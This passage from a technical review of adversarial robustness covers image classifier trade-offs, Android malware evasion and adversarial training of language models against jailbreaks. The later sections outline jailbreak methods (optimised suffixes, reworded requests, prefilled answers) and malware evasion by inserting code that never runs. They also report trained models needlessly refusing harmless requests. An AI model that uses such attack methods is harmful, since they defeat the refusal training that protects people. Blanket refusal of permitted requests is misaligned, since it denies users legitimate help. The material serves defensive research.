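A smaller perturbation budget should reduce the loss of clean accuracy under every explanation, so the steady trend in Tsipras's CIFAR-10 results doesn't favour any of them. In Raghunathan's experiments, the gap shrank with more data, which supports limited data as a major cause. The remaining 4.6 points could come from any of the other causes, or from still having too few images.

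Larger models clearly help when the original network is small. Yang and colleagues trained two MNIST networks with TRADES at β = 6 and a budget of 0.1. Compared with ordinary training, the smaller network lost 1.7 points of clean accuracy, while the larger one gained 0.1. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) describe consistent theoretical results in which a smoother classifier needs more parameters.

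On CIFAR-10, model size seems less likely to be the main limit. Schmidt and colleagues trained a wide residual network that fit the whole training set under attack but reached only 47% robust accuracy on test images. Prach and Lampert found that networks designed for robustness could fit their training images robustly, and could generalise well when they didn't have to be robust. Both results suggest a larger network would help mainly by generalising better. Researchers can test this in scaling-law studies that vary model size and data together.

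## Choosing the balance and lowering the cost

A robust classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs than a standard one, so it is worth using only if attacks are common or harmful enough. A designer can estimate how common attacks have to be, then look for training methods that reduce the extra mistakes.

### A break-even calculation

Let q be the share of inputs that attackers have altered, and let an error on an altered input cost k times as much as one on an ordinary input. A classifier with clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R then has an expected cost per input of

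(1 − q)(1 − C) + kq(1 − R).

A second classifier with higher clean accuracy C₀ and lower robust accuracy R₀ has the same expected cost when

q / (1 − q) = (C₀ − C) / (k(R − R₀)).

In the ImageNet experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ordinary training gave 84.19% accuracy on clean images and 0% on attacked ones, the gradient penalty gave 77.78% and 51.58%, and PGD-3 training gave 77.20% and 56.12%. Compared with ordinary training, the penalty loses 6.41 points on clean images and gains 51.58 on attacked ones. If all errors are equally harmful, the penalty is the better choice once attackers alter more than about 11% of inputs. If an error on an attacked input is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 1.2%.

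With equal costs, the three networks would make these numbers of errors per 1,000 inputs:

| Share of inputs attacked | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 167 | 225 | 230 |
| 5% | 200 | 235 | 239 |
| 20% | 326 | 275 | 270 |

The gradient penalty makes the fewest errors only between 11.1% and 11.3%, above which PGD-3 training makes fewer. The penalty's shorter training time is the better reason to choose it.

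### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that q and k are known and are the same for every classifier. It also assumes that attackers start from the same mix of images as ordinary users, stay within 4/255, and do as much damage as AutoAttack. A weaker attacker would leave the ordinary network with some accuracy, which would raise the threshold.

Attackers also respond to the defence, which can raise or lower the threshold. If the penalised network deterred every attack, it would be the better choice wherever attackers would alter more than 7.6% of the ordinary network's inputs. If attackers instead switched to a perturbation that halved the penalised network's robust accuracy, the threshold would rise to about 20%.

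Some attackers need only one success. The penalised network misclassifies 48.4% of attacked images, so an attacker who can choose among three unrelated images has about an 86% chance that at least one will work. Against such an attacker, the designer should replace R with the chance that the attack fails on every image, which is about 14% here.

### Setting the budget, the penalty and the share of clean images

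The training budget has the largest effect. In Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, separate ResNet-18 networks trained with PGD at five budgets had these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Training budget | Clean | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 95.1% | 2.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
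| 2/255 | 91.1% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |

Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only two points and raised robust accuracy at 2/255 by 69 points. A designer who expects attacks of 2/255 but trains at 8/255 instead of 2/255 loses seven points of accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The figures for 8/255 are unusually low, since Pan and Yao measured 44.3% for PGD training with the same architecture. Robust overfitting over the 200 epochs is a likely reason, so the pattern is more informative than the exact values.

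The penalty weight, β in TRADES, matters less when training data are plentiful. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 50 million generated images. Raising β from 3 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 94.35% to 93.07% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 70.69%. In Zhang's earlier experiments, which used far less data, a larger β had increased robustness considerably. Hou and Liu also point to a 2020 result by Gowal and colleagues, who matched the tradeoffs of TRADES by changing only the budget in PGD training. It therefore makes sense to choose the budget first and then adjust β on held-out images.

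Increasing the share of clean images usually raises clean accuracy, but its effect on robustness varies. Hou and Liu raised this share from 20% to 50% in networks trained for several perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network gained 0.7 points of clean accuracy but lost 4.6 points of accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 gained 4.2 points of clean accuracy and lost no robustness.

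### Unlabelled and generated images

If a shortage of data causes part of the loss in clean accuracy, more images should help. One option is robust self-training, in which an ordinary network labels the extra images. A network that Carmon and colleagues trained with unlabelled data in 2019 has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to RobustBench.

Another option is to generate the images. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise step by step. They trained it on the classifier's original training images, so the method needs no further photographs. The classifier learns from both real and generated images, with TRADES as the training loss. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255. The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width.

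| Network | Generated images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Clean and robust accuracy rose together. Training length and network size changed too, so the images don't account for the whole gain. Image quality also matters. Gowal and colleagues had trained the same WideResNet-70-16 on 100 million images from an older generator, and it reached only 88.74% clean and 66.11% robust accuracy.

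Generated images can replace nearly all the real ones in training. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer on real CIFAR-10 images alone, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. These figures rose to 94.4% and 73.8% with 90% generated images, and to 94.4% and 73.6% with only generated images.

A diffusion model can also help through its internal features. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) added a penalty that pulls the classifier's features for an attacked image towards the diffusion model's features for the original image with a little noise added. In training without generated images, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and AutoAttack accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. With 20 million generated images, the gains shrank to 0.7 and 0.6 points.

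The diffusion model's training objective seems to matter. When the researchers instead used features from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, robust accuracy was 62.6%, below the 63.4% they got without the penalty.

On ImageNet at 4/255, they started from a ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network already trained on other images without labels. Adversarial training gave it 71.9% clean and 49.4% robust accuracy. Adding four million generated images raised these to 74.4% and 54.3%, and also adding the feature penalty raised them to 76.3% and 56.4%.

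### Large vision transformers

Vision transformers can fit complicated patterns but overfit small datasets, which is probably why they had done poorly in robust training on CIFAR-10. Training on generated images removes much of this disadvantage. With 50 million generated images and 2,000 epochs of training, the transformer ViT-L/2 reached 94.75% clean accuracy and 72.17% under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-70-16 of similar size reached 93.25% and 70.69%. Training the transformer for 10,000 epochs raised its scores to 95.76% and 74.97%.

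The longer training thus added more robustness than the change of architecture. At the speed Wu and colleagues report, the longer training would take about 43 hours on a large cluster of specialised chips. Switching the optimiser from standard stochastic gradient descent to one called Lion raised the clean accuracy of the smaller ViT-B/2 from 75.1% to 94.4%.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

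A designer can also combine two trained classifiers by taking a weighted average of their predicted probabilities, for example with a weight of 0.6 on the robust classifier and 0.4 on the ordinary one. Under attack, the ordinary classifier may put all its probability on one wrong class, which gives that class a lead of 0.4. The mixture still classifies the image correctly if the robust classifier's lead for the correct class is greater than 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. On a clean image, a confident ordinary classifier can correct a robust one that is wrong by a small margin.

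Mixing therefore works well if the robust classifier is confident when it is right under attack and unsure when it is wrong on clean images. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method by Bai and colleagues, mixes the classifiers nonlinearly and needs no further training. According to Bunzel, it comes closer to the best ordinary classifier in clean accuracy than any other CIFAR-10 network that RobustBench lists for l∞ attacks. It trails by 4.27 points, which implies a clean accuracy of 95.23%.

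HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10*, a list of published results, gives exactly this clean accuracy for another mixed classifier that uses adaptive smoothing, so one of the two listings may name the wrong method. That classifier has 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. By the break-even formula, if all errors count equally, it beats the 2023 WideResNet-70-16 unless attackers alter more than 43% of inputs. Its disadvantages are that every prediction requires running two networks and that evaluators have to attack the mixture as a whole.

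### One network for several budgets

A defender who faces attacks of different strengths might train a separate network for each budget. Hou and Liu instead train one network that receives the budget ε as an additional input. A small module uses it to rescale and shift the internal features:

new features = (1 + Γ(ε)) × old features + B(ε),

where the module learns the functions Γ and B. Training draws a budget at random, attacks at that budget, and tells the network which one it was. The module adds 4.6% to the number of weights in a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy compares with that of the separate networks as follows:

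| Budget | Separate, PGD-20 | Single, PGD-20 | Separate, AutoAttack | Single, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.3% | 80.5% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 66.4% | 56.1% | 54.7% |
| 8/255 | 43.1% | 45.2% | 31.3% | 25.3% |

Hou and Liu's network does worse than the separate ones under AutoAttack at 2/255 or above, despite their claim that it matches or beats them under every attack they tried. With a wide residual network, it falls 13 points short at 8/255. The large gap between the PGD and AutoAttack results suggests that 20 steps of PGD were too weak a test.

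The network also can't have its best clean accuracy and its best robustness at once, because someone has to set the budget. With the budget at zero, its accuracy is 93.9% on clean inputs but only 11.7% under PGD at 8/255. Raising the budget to 8/255 changes these figures to 87.4% and 45.2%. This could suit an operator who raises the setting when an attack seems likely, but it doesn't help much against an unnoticed attacker.

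### Training fewer images or weights at full strength

*Robust Alignment*, the 2026 paper that weakened the training attack on images near the decision boundary, also adds a new penalty. During training, the method makes two randomly cropped or otherwise altered copies of an image, attacks both and blends the results. The penalty is the difference between the model's prediction on this blend and its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This should make predictions change gradually as the image changes.

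The gains are small. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues report 83.7% clean and 47.9% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for PGD training. An older method that also penalises inconsistent predictions reached 83.4% and 47.7%, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on the new ideas. A version with averaged weights improved on a similar recent method by 0.7 points in clean accuracy and 0.9 in robust accuracy.

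Sparse fine-tuning, which adversarially trains only about 5% of a network's weights, does more to reduce memory use than to preserve clean accuracy. For the vision transformer that became slightly more robust this way, Wang and colleagues report that peak memory fell from 6.6 GiB with full training to 5.6 GiB, while training time stayed the same. Clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%, and AutoAttack accuracy rose from 41.2% to 41.6%. If errors on clean and altered inputs matter equally, the sparse version is better only when attackers alter at least about 85% of inputs. With the TRADES loss, sparse fine-tuning instead gained 0.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.3 points of robustness.

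### Scaling laws for robust training

Generated data and larger networks both help, but they require more computation. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how far these two methods can improve robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million images from seven generator versions of differing quality. With few exceptions, they used each image only once in training.

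They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Lower is better, and their generators ranged from 35.5 to 1.65. One of their three formulas for the loss under attack can be written as

loss = A / Nᵃ + B(1 + FID)ᵛ / Dᵇ + E(1 + FID)ᵘ,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third remains however large both become, but better images reduce it. The formula also predicted the losses on two sets of images that the researchers had left out when fitting it.

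Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. Minimising the loss for a fixed amount of computation gives the best division between network and data:

- N grows in proportion to computation^(b/(a+b)), with a fitted exponent of 0.48.
- D grows in proportion to computation^(a/(a+b)), with a fitted exponent of 0.52.

With 100 times as much computation, the best network would be about 9 times as large and the best dataset about 11 times as large. With the worst generator, a simpler fit gave exponents of 0.73 for network size and 0.27 for dataset size, so when the generated images are poor, it is better to use more of the computation for a larger network.

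According to the formulas, the 2023 record network was too large for its training data. A WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network with 267 million weights. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a WideResNet-94-16 on 500 million samples, including some real images, and reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. Designers can also use more computation in training to get a smaller network that runs faster. Halving the size of the best network requires only about 10% more training computation for the same loss.

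The same formulas predict that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors of the time, compared with a little over 10²¹ operations for the record network. This forecast extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude of computation from one family of networks on one dataset, so a better architecture or training method could change it considerably.

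### When the attack changes the right answer

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether people could classify the images that the network got wrong. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions and then the originals, and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

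If people got the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, and GPT-4's would be 85.31%. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) no longer fitted their label, somewhat fewer than the roughly 10% that people got wrong. In 39% of these invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One picture labelled as a horse, for example, no longer looked like one.

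Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. A perfect score at 8/255 isn't a sensible target, because the network would have to keep labels that people would reject.

The study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. Their accuracy on the attacked versions was about 64%, which the paper describes as 25% lower than on the originals. If this means percentage points, they misclassified about 11% of the originals, so nearly a third of their errors on the attacked versions might have happened without any attack. The close match between human accuracy and the predicted plateau could therefore be partly a coincidence. The invalid images are stronger evidence that the budget is too large for some CIFAR-10 photographs.

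### The best scores since 2024

When Bunzel examined RobustBench in July 2026, its newest entry dated from 2024. The most robust network in each group used MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network's internal features after training. The table compares these networks with the ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues:

| Dataset and budget | MeanSparse: clean | MeanSparse: AutoAttack | ViT-L/2: clean | ViT-L/2: AutoAttack |
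|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 97.00% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, l∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, l∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | not tested | not tested |

The transformer is usually the better choice. If all errors are equally harmful, MeanSparse is better only when attackers alter more than 87% of CIFAR-10 inputs under the l∞ budget, or 91% of CIFAR-100 inputs. HyperAI lists a higher AutoAttack score for CIFAR-10, 82.6%, but that network has random components, so RobustBench would exclude it.

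Robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 now sacrifice much less clean accuracy than they did in 2017. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. If attacks reduce its accuracy to zero, Mądry's network, with 87.1% clean and 44.0% robust accuracy, is more accurate overall only when attackers alter at least 22% of inputs. For ViT-L/2 the threshold is about 5%. Robust accuracy has risen by only 1.6 points since Bartoldson's network.

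Generated data can make this progress look more general than it is. The scores are accurate, since the test images are real, but they reflect both better training methods and up to hundreds of millions of additional images. Researchers also train the generators to imitate the benchmark's own photographs and judge them by how closely they do so, so the resulting robustness may carry over less well to images from other sources. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, which means a network's accuracy on its training images can overstate how well it has learned.

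Their tests show that a higher l∞ score need not mean better protection in general. The WideResNet-28-10 trained for l∞ attacks with 20 million generated images had 67.31% accuracy under those attacks and 70.25% under l2 attacks of size 0.5. On the same two tests, the WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million images scored 70.69% and 69.78%, and a modified version of it scored 71.07% and 68.71%.

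## Malware, text and language models

An attacker can change each pixel in an image by a tiny amount, such as 8/255 of its range, but can only change programs and text in discrete steps. One wrong edit may stop a program from running. An attacker may also rewrite an entire message without making it less useful for the attack. A limit on the norm of the change therefore describes these attackers poorly, and researchers have had to find other ways to represent what they can do.

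### What an attacker can change in an app

Demontis, Melis and colleagues studied Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Drebin inspects an app's files without running it and records each feature, such as a permission, a call to a system function or a network address, as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A linear support vector machine adds the weights of the features that are present and labels the app malicious if the total is zero or higher.

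Malware altered to evade a classifier still has to work. Adding features is fairly safe, because an app can request a permission it never uses or contain code it never runs. Removing features is riskier, because an app that no longer requests a permission loses the functions that depend on it. Demontis and colleagues therefore let the attacker add any feature but remove only those found in the code, not those in the manifest, the file where an app declares its permissions and components.

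An l∞ budget is useless for binary features, because a budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows every feature to change. The number of changed features is a better measure, and it equals the l1 norm of the change.

### A linear classifier with bounded weights

By the dual-norm rule, the way to resist an l1 attacker is to limit the largest weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore added bounds to the usual support vector machine:

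minimise over w and b: ½‖w‖₂² + C · (total hinge loss), with lower bound ≤ wₖ ≤ upper bound for every feature k.

Training takes ordinary gradient steps and clips any weight that leaves its bounds. The bounds can differ between features, so a designer could set tighter ones for features that are easily changed. In the experiments, all features had the same two bounds, which the researchers chose by weighing detection without attacks against detection under simulated attacks.

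The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary classifier and 0.5 in the bounded one. If a malicious app has a score of 4.8, an attacker might need only two changes to evade the ordinary classifier but would need at least ten to evade the bounded one.

The researchers trained on 30,000 apps and set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless apps as malware. Against an attacker who knew the weights, the ordinary classifier's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes. The bounded classifier's rate fell that far only after 15 changes, a 7.5-fold improvement, though the researchers describe it as about tenfold. Without an attack, the bounded classifier detected only slightly less malware than the ordinary one.

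The protection disappears if the attacker can change many features. Malware can then have almost the same features as a harmless app, and no learning algorithm can separate the two. A version that used only manifest features, which the attacker couldn't remove, didn't solve this problem, and it detected much less malware even without an attack.

### Changing features and changing real programs

The simulated attacker edits a list of zeros and ones, but a real attacker has to produce a working app. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls these feature-space and problem-space attacks. The difference is small for images, because an attacker can apply a computed perturbation directly to the pixels. For software, no general procedure turns a desired list of features into a program. Code that adds one feature usually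 adds others, and these side effects can make the app look more or less suspicious.

Pierazzi and colleagues defined a realistic attack by four constraints: which changes the attacker can make automatically, what the program must still do, whether it looks plausible to a human analyst, and whether the changes survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. They then built an attack that inserts pieces of harmless apps into malware in such a way that the pieces never run. The test used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018.

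The attack evaded both Drebin and the bounded classifier every time, usually in under two minutes per app, excluding apps on which the modification software crashed. The bounded classifier forced the attacker to add more features, but the modified apps' general statistics looked about as normal as those of apps made to evade Drebin. Counting changed features had therefore overestimated the attacker's effort.

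The defence also reduced detection more here, even without an attack. Drebin detected 5,330 of 5,952 malicious test apps (90%) and the bounded classifier detected 4,108 (69%). Each classifier used its own threshold instead of a common false-alarm rate, which may explain part of the difference from the 2017 result.

Feature-space defences can still be useful. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the classifier. Resisting every permitted feature change would therefore stop all such attacks, but the bounded classifier resists only a limited number of changes. A monotonic classifier, in which added features can only make an app more suspicious, would stop attacks that only add harmless features. However, Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier classifier of this kind for Windows malware had many false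 alarms and detected 13% less malware on average.

Newer evaluations test both attacks that change the features and attacks that change working apps. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes an Android malware competition with a track for each. Malware evolves, so designers have to keep updating their classifiers. *REPLICANT* (2026) finds that updating an adversarially trained classifier with newer apps restores its ordinary performance but weakens its robustness.

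### Perturbing word embeddings

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that attackers can misspell words, replace them with synonyms or rewrite whole sentences. They can't make any of these edits by following a gradient smoothly from one text to another. But language networks first turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can change by any amount.

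In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016), Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow trained on embeddings shifted by the same l2 step that Lyu's team had used for images, with one budget ε for all the embeddings in a text. The shifted embeddings generally match no real text. The researchers also normalised the embeddings, because a network could otherwise make them so large that a perturbation of size ε had little effect. On film reviews, adversarial training cut test error from 7.39% to 6.21%. Virtual adversarial training, which penalises changed predictions and needs no labels, cut it to 5.91%.

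Two later methods applied the idea to large pretrained language networks. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2020) minimises

L(θ) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ)) + KL(f(x + δ) ‖ f(x))] + μ · D.

The middle term penalises changed predictions, as TRADES does, but measures the divergence in both directions. D measures the same two-way divergence between the predictions of the current network and its previous version, which discourages abrupt changes during training.

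*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) instead makes multi-step training more efficient:

1. Start from a random perturbation of the embeddings.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass, which gives gradients for both the embeddings and the weights.
3. Save the weight gradient, and use the embedding gradient to move the perturbation, keeping it within the budget.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K passes, then update the weights with the average of the saved gradients.

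Unlike ordinary PGD training, FreeLB trains the model on every attack step. It raised the average score on the GLUE collection of language tasks from 78.3 to 79.4 for BERT-base, a widely used language model, and from 88.5 to 88.8 for the stronger RoBERTa-large.

These are gains in ordinary accuracy, which are weak evidence of resistance to edited text. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), further training on a hate-speech dataset raised GPT-2's accuracy by 3.67% on average but also raised the success rate of attacks by 20.4%. That study didn't use adversarial training, but it shows that a text classifier can become more accurate and easier to fool at the same time.

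### Prompts as evasion attacks

A large language model writes its answer one token at a time, choosing each token from predicted probabilities. Developers train such models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway. It is an evasion attack because the attacker changes only the input to a finished model.

A photograph altered to fool an image classifier should still show the same object, but a jailbreak can look nothing like the original request. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines robustness by the model's output, which should not be harmful whatever the prompt.

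Finding the worst prompt to train against would require an enormous search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a request. Automated attacks examine only a tiny part of this space, but even this partial search takes too long to repeat throughout training. R2D2, an early defence that trains on optimised suffixes (strings of tokens added to the end of a request), needs about 2,570 passes through the model for each adversarial example.

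### Training on perturbed embeddings

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) replaced the search over prompts with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Each step adjusts every number in the embeddings at once, so one example needs 20 passes through the model. Updating the model on one batch took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 for R2D2.

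Their main method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests x, each with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ŷ. The attack looks for the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most likely. The model then learns to minimise

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′),

where x′ and y′ come from ordinary conversations. The three terms make refusals more likely under attack, make harmful answers less likely, and keep the model useful.

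Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.5. The first two terms add up to 1.61 − 0.69 = 0.92. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.05, the sum falls to 0.22 − 3.00 = −2.77. The second term has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it even if everything else got worse. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore made both terms nearly flat beyond a cutoff.

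A variant called CAPO needs no ordinary conversations in its training data. It compares each answer's log-probability with that under the original model. It then penalises the squared difference between the safe answer's advantage and a fixed target. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, so training pushes the model less towards refusing everything. CAPO needed 299 times fewer passes than R2D2 over all of training.

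Both methods made models with 2 to 7 billion weights harder to attack with real text. None of the main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO. The perturbations were necessary, since the same training without them gave no robustness in a test on another model.

The comparison with R2D2 is less certain. On the model Zephyr-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues found that an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request succeeded 10% of the time against CAT and 40% against R2D2. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) tested the released models with the same kind of attack and reported 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. Both studies used only 40 harmful requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the reversal. Differences in how the researchers ran the attack or judged the answers probably also contributed.

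### Training on perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues suggest in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) that this could work better because later layers represent more abstract features. Many different prompts might lead to similar internal states, so training on those states could protect against prompts that are missing from the training data.

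In the jailbreak experiments, the attack targeted layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate l2 budget for each. It used projected gradient descent to search for perturbations that made the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. It perturbed only the prompt positions, so it couldn't alter the answer's tokens directly. The model was then trained to refuse despite the perturbations. For Llama-3-8B, the newer model, training also penalised changes from the original model's predictions on ordinary conversations.

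The full method combined perturbed activations with perturbed embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, it compared with ordinary refusal training as follows:

| Training | Rewording attack | Optimised suffix | Answer already begun | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.9% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 3.9% | 13.5% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With perturbations | 3.3% | 0.9% | 6.8% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

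The first three results are attack success rates. In the third attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of a compliant answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In a similar experiment on Llama-2-7B, the method needed about nine times as many passes as refusal training, and R2D2 needed about 6,500 times as many.

### Needless refusals

A model can resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked more politely. It also answered dangerous requests when they were phrased politely. The harmful requests used in training were mostly commands, so the model had partly learned to refuse commands, whether or not they were harmful. Their own models showed the same tendency in conversation, although CAT refused far less often than R2D2 on a set of 40 harmless commands.

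Standard benchmarks such as MMLU can miss this problem because they are usually run without the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message in a conversation. A model that refuses most requests in a chat may still answer multiple-choice questions correctly.

*MixAT* measured excessive refusal, a drawback of adversarial training, with XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to reveal it. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. "Any attack" is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. Sheshadri's team released the latent-training model.

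| Training | Optimised suffix | Rewording attack | Any attack | XSTest requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% | 60.8% |
| CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% | 58.0% |
| Latent training | 0.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 63.6% | 58.3% |
| MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 59.1% |

MixAT rephrases a harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased text. This greatly reduced successful attacks, but the model refused 60% of the harmless requests. Its MMLU score barely reflected these refusals, falling by less than two points. Its score on open-ended conversations also fell, from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100.

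The latent-training result also shows that the measured rate of needless refusals depends heavily on which harmless requests are used. Sheshadri's team had found almost none with requests that GPT-4 had written to resemble the harmful ones in style. XSTest is harder, and it overstates the rate in ordinary use, where few requests look alarming. If 1% of a service's requests resembled XSTest, MixAT would cause about six extra refusals per 1,000 requests. People who often ask about medicine, crime or computer security would get many more.

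The trade-off varies between models. Zephyr-7B trained with MixAT answered 74.0% of the XSTest requests, and the rate at which at least one attack succeeded fell from 100% to 15.0%. CAT was worse on both measures, with 50.0% of requests answered and an attack success rate of 67.5%. Training on more harmless requests that look dangerous may also help. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) adds 128 of them to its training data for this reason.

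### From continuous perturbations to real prompts

Robustness to perturbed embeddings does not guarantee robustness to real edits. For 7-billion-parameter models such as Mistral-7B, Xhonneux and colleagues set the perturbation limit, ε, to 0.05 times the average length of an embedding. Two unrelated embeddings of that length would typically be about 1.4 lengths apart, or 28 times ε. Replacing a single word can therefore move the input far outside the region covered by training, and rewriting the request changes nearly every token.

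The protection still carries over to some attacks. In one experiment, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under embedding attacks and under optimised suffixes. Judging by the reported p-value, they calculated this from about four models, all versions of the small model Gemma, so it is weak evidence for other models or attacks. In the *MixAT* results for Llama-3-8B, CAT cut the success rate of optimised suffixes from 47.5% to 7.5% but did not protect against rewording.

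Hu and colleagues found a larger gap with prompts that read like natural language. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document, to generate prompts that would plausibly precede a given harmful answer. They tested 100 harmful requests on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Optimised suffix | Generated prompts | Any attack | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
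| Original model | 39% | 98% | 100% | 0.66 |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 0.46 |
| Latent training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 0.44 |
| MixAT with optimised suffixes | 4% | 77% | 77% | 0.46 |
| Distributional training | 8% | 32% | 36% | 0.46 |

The XSTest scores aren't comparable with those in *MixAT*, where the same original model scored 98%. Within each study, though, embedding and latent training both made the model refuse many more harmless requests. In Hu's tests, the model was still vulnerable to most of the generated prompts after either type of training.

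Hu and colleagues explain the gap by distinguishing weaknesses peculiar to one model from weaknesses in the data that many models learn from. Gradient attacks mostly find the first kind. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports this distinction with the finding that sequences of embeddings optimised to jailbreak one model didn't work on others, even though text jailbreaks often do. Training on embedding attacks may therefore remove a model's own weak points without teaching it to recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar wording.

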